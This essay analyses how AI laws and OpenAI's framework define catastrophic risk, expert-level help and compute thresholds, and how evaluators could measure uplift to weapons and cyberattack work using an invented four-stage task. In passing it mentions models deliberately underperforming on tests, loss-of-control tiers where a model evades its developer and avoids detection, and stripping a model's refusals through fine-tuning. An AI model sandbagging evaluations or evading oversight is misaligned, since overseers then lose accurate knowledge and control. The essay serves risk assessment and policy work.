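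A dispute could arise after an attack. If a chemical weapon seriously injured 60 people and the attacker had used a chatbot, the chatbot's developer would have to decide whether the harm resulted from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. If so, California would require the developer to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York and Illinois would generally require a report within 72 hours. The attacker's conversations with the model would be the best evidence, and specialists could compare them with the advice they would have given. Reporting an incident that turned out not to qualify would do a developer little harm, so a cautious one might never need to settle what the phrase means.

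A court is more likely to have to interpret what counts as expert-level help if a state accuses a company of misleading the public. California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it allows statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had judged its model's help to be below expert level could therefore win by showing that its interpretation was reasonable, even if the court preferred another one. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer.

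Only California's attorney general can sue for these fines, but employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for raising concerns. The law protects them if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company had violated the law's rules for frontier developers. If an employee relied on the first ground, a court could interpret the phrase in an employment case.

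Courts have had little opportunity to interpret the phrase, since California's law has applied only since January 2026 and the other two take effect a year later. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules to implement the law, which might include guidance on what counts as expert-level before a court decides the question. New York can also impose fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. An earlier text of the Illinois law, from the Illinois General Assembly, has the same maximum.

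Illinois requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The auditors can see unredacted versions of what a company publishes, and they must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework without confirming that its thresholds are set at the right level. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* covers the law's audit requirements and its links to federal rules.

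California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These reviews will cover the figures for computing power and revenue, but the state has no similar plan to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which needs the most interpretation.

### Why laws count computing power

The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition applies to them, how simple it is to apply, and whether outsiders can check it. Computing power does well on all three. Suppose a company plans to run 50,000 chips for 60 days, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second:

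50,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

A company training a model just above a computing-power threshold knows before it starts that the model will exceed it. An outsider who knew how many chips the company used and how long they ran could roughly estimate the total. Measuring computing power doesn't require anyone to recruit virologists or agree on what a novice is, and a model can't lower the figure by deliberately doing badly on a test.

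Computing power also gives a reasonable first estimate of which models are most capable. If a law covered developers only after a test showed their models were dangerous, it would need some other way to make them run the test. A government can instead use computing power to identify a small group of companies, then require them to test for dangerous abilities.

The main disadvantage is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, the training needed to match a model at the threshold falls quickly:

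| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

A new model with the same ability would be outside the state laws after one year and also below the EU's figure after three. California's legislature recognised this problem, stating in the law that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require more legislation.

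California's annual review, which aims to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier" of development, could widen the gap. If the largest training runs keep growing, the department might recommend a higher computing threshold, which would exempt new models as capable as today's frontier models. Raising the threshold makes sense if the purpose is to follow the leading companies, but not if an ability that is dangerous today will still be dangerous in three years.

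Computing power also doesn't show what a model can do. The laws would cover two models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations equally, even if one developer had removed information about dangerous biology from the training data and the other had added more. The executive order partly dealt with this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a general-purpose model can also learn biology from ordinary text.

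Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after release. OpenAI let GPT-6 Astra run up to 64 copies of itself when it attacked a browser, and the computing power those copies used doesn't count towards the training total. Someone could also download a frontier model and remove its refusals with very little further training. That person probably wouldn't count as a frontier developer under California's definition, because it covers people who used, or intended to use, the required computing power themselves.

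These objections are stronger against using compute to decide which models are dangerous than against using it to decide who must test them. A dangerous model below the threshold may get no legally required assessment, which is worse than making the developer of a harmless model above it do some testing and paperwork. This is a reason to set the threshold low, as the EU has done, and to have another way to cover models below it. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that its model doesn't.

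### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices meet these legal requirements. It is the company's safety framework under California's law and a public summary of the one it needs under the EU's Code. OpenAI groups California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks under one name, divides them into four categories, and describes three capability tiers for most categories.

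OpenAI divides the idea of "expert-level assistance" between its existing novice and expert thresholds, which it reuses as the middle and highest tiers for weapons. The phrase itself doesn't appear in the tiers. A model that gives experts only a minor advantage, or lowers barriers for them, stays in the lowest tier. California's clause covers any expert-level help that could contribute to mass harm, regardless of who receives it.

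OpenAI's middle and highest weapons tiers also leave out nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI explains that nuclear weapons require scarce materials and classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Those are good reasons to give the risk lower priority, but the omission leaves the company with no specific threshold for two of the four types of weapon in the state laws.

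In other categories, OpenAI specifies which people a model helps or matches, where the law doesn't. The middle tier for cyberattacks repeats the wording of the High level in its Preparedness Framework but specifies that the help goes to "small organizations". For loss of control, the law refers only to a model that evades its developer or user. OpenAI's middle tier describes a model that is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably avoid detection. OpenAI accepts that such a model may still have relative strengths and weaknesses, but it doesn't say how large a weakness the model can have and still count as equivalent. It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

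The framework's general definition of severe harm mentions deaths but, unlike the state laws, doesn't mention serious injuries. An attack that seriously injured 500 people and killed nobody would clearly meet California's figure. OpenAI could still treat it as severe, because its definition gives the death toll only as an example.

OpenAI doesn't specify which tier counts as a catastrophic risk in law. It considers the likelihood and scale of harm and how well its safeguards work, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. A model in the highest tier can therefore still be eligible for release, as GPT-6 Astra was under the Preparedness Framework.

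OpenAI still uses its voluntary Preparedness Framework alongside its legal framework, and notes that the voluntary one doesn't depend on compute thresholds. A small model trained with 10²⁴ operations could therefore fall under the voluntary framework without being a frontier model in California. In the voluntary framework, OpenAI also promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards. The legal framework doesn't include that promise. California can fine a large developer for not following its own legal framework, so breaking the promise would probably not be a violation by itself, although a misleading statement about it could be.

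## How an uneven profile fares under each threshold

The thresholds described so far measure models against different things, so they can give opposite verdicts on the same model. An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose a job has four stages, and failing at any one of them ruins the whole job. The table gives the chance of success at each stage:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Average | Whole job |
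|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% | 25% | 0.24% |
| Model | 95% | 90% | 20% | 90% | 74% | 15% |
| Expert | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 41% |
| Novice with the model | 95% | 90% | 40% | 90% | 79% | 31% |
| Expert with the model | 95% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 89% | 62% |

If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the job is the product of the four chances. For the model alone, that is:

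0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15

The last two rows assume that each person does the stages they are better at than the model and leaves the rest to it. The expert and the novice therefore each do only the third stage, which is the novice's best and the model's worst.

### Opposite verdicts

The model multiplies the novice's chance of completing the job by about 128, because it makes success 4.75 times as likely at the first stage, 3 times at the second and 9 times at the fourth. It multiplies the expert's chance by only 1.5. The two gains are much closer in percentage points, at 31 for the novice and 21 for the expert.

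The next table applies the main human-based thresholds and tests to these figures, leaving aside any requirements about the type of weapon or the amount of harm:

| Question | Where it arises | Figures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many times likelier is a novice to succeed? | Anthropic's planning trial | 128 | Crossed |
| How many points does a novice gain? | Amazon's trial | 31 | Crossed |
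| Does the model significantly help experts? | CB-2, February 2026 | 41% to 62% | Probably crossed |
| Does it enable an expert to do something new? | OpenAI's Critical level for biology | Expert alone already reaches 41% | Probably not crossed |
| Can it replace an expert throughout the job? | CB-2, May 2026 | 15% against 41% | Not crossed |
| Does it outscore experts? | Virology Capabilities Test | Ahead at three stages, behind on average | Depends on the scoring |
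| Is its help as good as an expert's? | State laws | Better at three stages | Probably crossed |

The replacement verdict is closer than the model's 15 percent success rate when tested alone would suggest. Novices who used the model instead of recruiting an expert would succeed 31 percent of the time, three quarters as often as the expert.

The model might also cross a threshold based on a task and a target, like OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, since ten independent attempts would give it an 81 percent chance of completing the job at least once. Applying Google DeepMind's thresholds based on expected harm would require knowing how many novices and experts would try. The example does not show whether the model would cross thresholds based on the rate of progress or on computing power.

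A model can cross the expert threshold before the novice one. Suppose another model is useless except at the third stage, where it succeeds 99 percent of the time. It would raise the expert's chance from 41 to 51 percent, but the novice's only from 0.24 to 0.59 percent. If a company introduced safeguards only when a model started to help novices, they would come too late for this one.

### Knowing when to trust the model

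The example assumes that people know which stages to leave to the model. If they don't, the results change a great deal:

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Works without the model | 0.24% | 41% |
| Always uses whichever is better | 31% | 62% |
| Chooses at random at each stage | 5% | 32% |
| Always follows the model | 15% | 15% |

Even a novice who chooses at random is about 22 times as likely to succeed with the model as without it. An expert who chooses at random would do better without the model. The conclusion that the model helps novices is therefore fairly reliable, but whether it helps experts depends on their judgement.

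Experiments suggest that people often judge this badly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When the AI was better than the person, the person's involvement often lowered performance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when they received wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI. More experienced radiologists were also affected, but less so.

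In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), software chose between a person's answer and GPT-5-mini's according to how confident each was. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9 percent of the questions correctly, and the combination answered 69.3 percent correctly. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78 percent. The software couldn't identify those questions because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so specialists might have added more.

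The closest evidence on novices and dangerous biology comes from Zhang and colleagues. In their study, novices using models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But on the molecular biology test they scored 25.3 percent, while a model alone scored 49.2 percent. Novices who said they were completely certain were right only about 45 percent of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the novices using models beat the best model by 27.8 to 21.1 percent, although a few participants had found some of the questions online.

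In the example, 31 percent is probably too high for a typical novice. A novice who simply followed the model would reach 15 percent, which is still far above 0.24 percent. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains why this difficulty is a lasting one. A model that is very good on average can still be hard to use well if its reliability varies from task to task and users can't tell where it is weak.

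### When the stages are not independent

Multiplying the four chances also assumes that success at one stage says nothing about the others. That is doubtful for people, because a careful novice is likely to be careful at every stage. Consider the opposite extreme, in which anyone who can get through their hardest stage also gets through the rest. The chance of completing the job is then the chance at the weakest stage:

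| | Independent stages | Fully dependent stages |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.24% | 10% |
| Novice with the model | 31% | 40% |
| Expert | 41% | 80% |
| Expert with the model | 62% | 80% |

The novice's gain falls only from 31 to 30 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 128 to 4, below the ratio of 5 that Anthropic treated as a significant added risk in its planning trial. The expert no longer gains anything. The true figures probably lie between these extremes, so multiplying separate stage results is likely to understate what unaided novices can do and overstate the ratio.

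Risk models make the same simplification. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats every step of an attack as necessary and uses this to justify a form of independence between steps. It accounts for some of the dependence through the AI's benchmark scores, since a model that does well at one step is likely to do well at others.

Stages can also depend on each other because someone has to hand the work from one to the next. In the example, the model does the first two stages, a person does the third, and the model does the last. If each of the two handovers had a one-in-ten chance of spoiling the job, the expert's chance with the model would fall from 62 to 50 percent. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of automation, argues that the share of steps AI can do is a misleading guide to its effect when steps depend on one another.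 AI is also more useful when the steps it can do are next to each other.

Retries can change the verdict on whether the model could replace an expert. Suppose the model can detect when the third stage has failed and can make up to five attempts at it. Its chance of passing that stage rises to 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵), and its chance of completing the job rises to 52 percent. An expert with the same five attempts would reach 51 percent. The model would then match the expert despite its weak stage, as long as it detects its failures and loses little from each one.

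### Why tiers work better for people

An employer can reasonably expect someone who succeeds at three hard stages of a job to succeed at the fourth. One reason is that students usually have to pass basic courses before taking advanced ones. Another is that human abilities tend to go together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises a century of psychological testing in which people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single number per person typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores across a varied set of tests.

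"Expert" is therefore a useful, if imperfect, summary of a person's abilities, but it can mislead when applied to a model. In the example, an evaluator who saw only the model's results at the first, second and fourth stages would expect about 90 percent at the third and be badly wrong.

Studies of benchmark scores find that abilities correlate even more strongly in models than in people. Krakauer finds that one number accounts for 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79 percent for 96 model versions on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid or practical work.

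Part of the reason is that newer models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer removes the trend over time, his figure falls from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu also finds a fall after a similar adjustment, but his estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. The benchmarks may also overlap in what they test.

Models show some signs of specialisation. Across four benchmarks, Krakauer's figure was 92 percent for models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64 percent for those from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. This is weak evidence because the later group contains only four models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three separable abilities. Zhu finds that describing each model with several numbers instead of one predicts its scores on an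 unseen work benchmark slightly better, explaining 81 rather than 77 percent of the variation, though the advantage disappears with some statistical methods.

None of this makes human tiers suitable for models, because every model could have the same weakness. Suppose that, at every stage, one earlier model succeeded half as often as the model in the example and another succeeded three quarters as often. Success rates at the different stages would be perfectly correlated across the three models, yet each model would be far worse at the third stage than at the others. The correlation would help predict the next model's success rates, but it wouldn't justify expecting that model to resemble a human expert.

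### Whether people and models find the same things hard

A human tier can describe a model only if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models and exam questions whose difficulty for students was known. On a scale where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation, the match was 0.13 for medical licensing questions and 0.39 for mathematics questions from an American university entrance exam. *RIDE* (2025) reports 0.34 for another set of mathematics questions, based on results from 35 models and human ratings of difficulty.

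The medical figure partly reflects a test that was too easy for the models. More than 90 percent of the models answered three quarters of the questions correctly, which leaves little to rank. Even among the third of the questions that students found hardest, 70 percent were easy for nearly all the models.

Few questions were easy for students but hard for models. On the four exams that Li and colleagues used, at most 1.3 percent of the questions that students found easiest were ones that more than half of the models got wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch word-puzzle items and found that they generally did better on items that more people had solved. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 items for which all three human answers were wrong. The researchers inspected these items but couldn't identify a single cause.

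Exams therefore provide good evidence that models can do what people find hard, but they reveal little about weaknesses like the one in the third stage. Such weaknesses seem more likely in work that exams leave out, such as the laboratory tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues. An evaluator who relied on exams might overlook the stage that determines whether anyone finishes the job.

### Rating what a task demands

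One alternative to human tiers is to describe each task by the abilities it requires and each model by how much of each ability it has. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for doing this. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above.

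The researchers had a language model rate more than 16,000 questions on every scale, then gave the questions to 15 models. They measured how each model's success changed as the demands rose to produce a profile of its abilities. In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model should fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Averages would hide this, since the model's average ability is higher than the task's average demand.

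The scale for the amount of work separates difficulty from length. Ten simple sums marked as one question are harder to get entirely right than one sum, but they don't require better arithmetic. The strict marking of the Virology Capabilities Test probably makes its questions harder to get right in the same way.

These profiles still depend on human judgement. People chose the abilities, wrote the descriptions of each level, and checked the language model's ratings against human ones. Someone also has to choose the rater, and *Scales++* (2025), which reused most of the scales, used GPT-4o. A company that based a threshold on such profiles would also have to decide which combination of abilities is dangerous.

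The main objection to the scales is that their abilities come largely from human psychology and may not be the right categories for models. Zhou and colleagues reply that they left out human concepts that reveal little about machines, such as working memory, and that the scales should be judged by how well they predict. Their ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on the text alone, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. This answers the objection well for benchmark questions, but months of laboratory work may depend on abilities that none of the 18 scales covers.

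### Estimating difficulty from AI results

Another approach uses no human categories at all and works out which tests are hard from how models do on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and choose the values that best fit this formula:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

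A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the parameter a sets how quickly the score changes with the gap between them. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

Applying the formula to the four-stage example shows why such a scale can't rank people and models together. If a is 1 and the model's capability is set at 0, the model's results imply a difficulty of about −2.9 for the first stage and 1.4 for the third. The expert's 80 percent at both stages then implies a capability of −1.6 based on the first stage and 2.8 based on the third, which would place the expert both well below the model and well above it. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues more generally that a test can fairly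 compare two populations only if it measures the same thing in both, which is called measurement invariance.

The main objection to the method is that a single number can't describe an uneven model. Ho and colleagues accept this but defend the simple version because it fits most results well. Among the exceptions, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, which suggests that developers specialise. An evaluator would have to look at such exceptions separately, since a threshold based on the single number wouldn't reflect them.

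Choosing the benchmarks and interpreting the result both require human judgement. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a capability score of 2.6 means little by itself, so they convert it into a time horizon, which depends on how long people take to complete tasks. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. These benchmarks matter most for a model close to a threshold.

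### Testing the stage that stops attackers

Evaluators can instead find the stage that holds attackers back and test whether a model removes the obstacle. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) developed this approach at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They studied more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and chose seven typical kinds of attack. Using records of past incidents and experts' estimates, they looked for the stages that required the most time, effort or skill from attackers. They selected 50 challenges that represent those stages.

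An early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, but only one of the 12 hardest. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also found that existing tests did not adequately cover stages such as avoiding detection.

In the four-stage example, the fourth stage is the novice's main obstacle. In a test of that stage alone, the model would succeed 90 percent of the time and the novice 10 percent, which would rightly raise concern. But if the model helped only with that stage, the novice would complete the job just 2.2 percent of the time, because the first stage would become the main obstacle. The strongest objection to the approach is that removing one obstacle may only expose the next. Rodriguez and colleagues, who expect attackers to adapt, propose continually updating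 the set of typical attacks and their obstacles. Evaluators could also test the next obstacle before a model removes the current one.

The approach depends on human estimates of where attackers struggle, even though it doesn't rank the model against a human tier. Rodriguez and colleagues call these estimates "subjective and context-dependent". Evaluators also have to decide which attackers to consider. The expert in the example has no weak stage, so a test built around the novice's obstacle would reveal little about how much the model helps experts.

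Evaluators would have to track the model's success at the third stage to find out when it could replace the expert. If that success rate rose from 20 to 80 percent, the model's average across the stages would rise only from 74 to 89 percent, but its chance of completing the job alone would rise from 15 to 62 percent.
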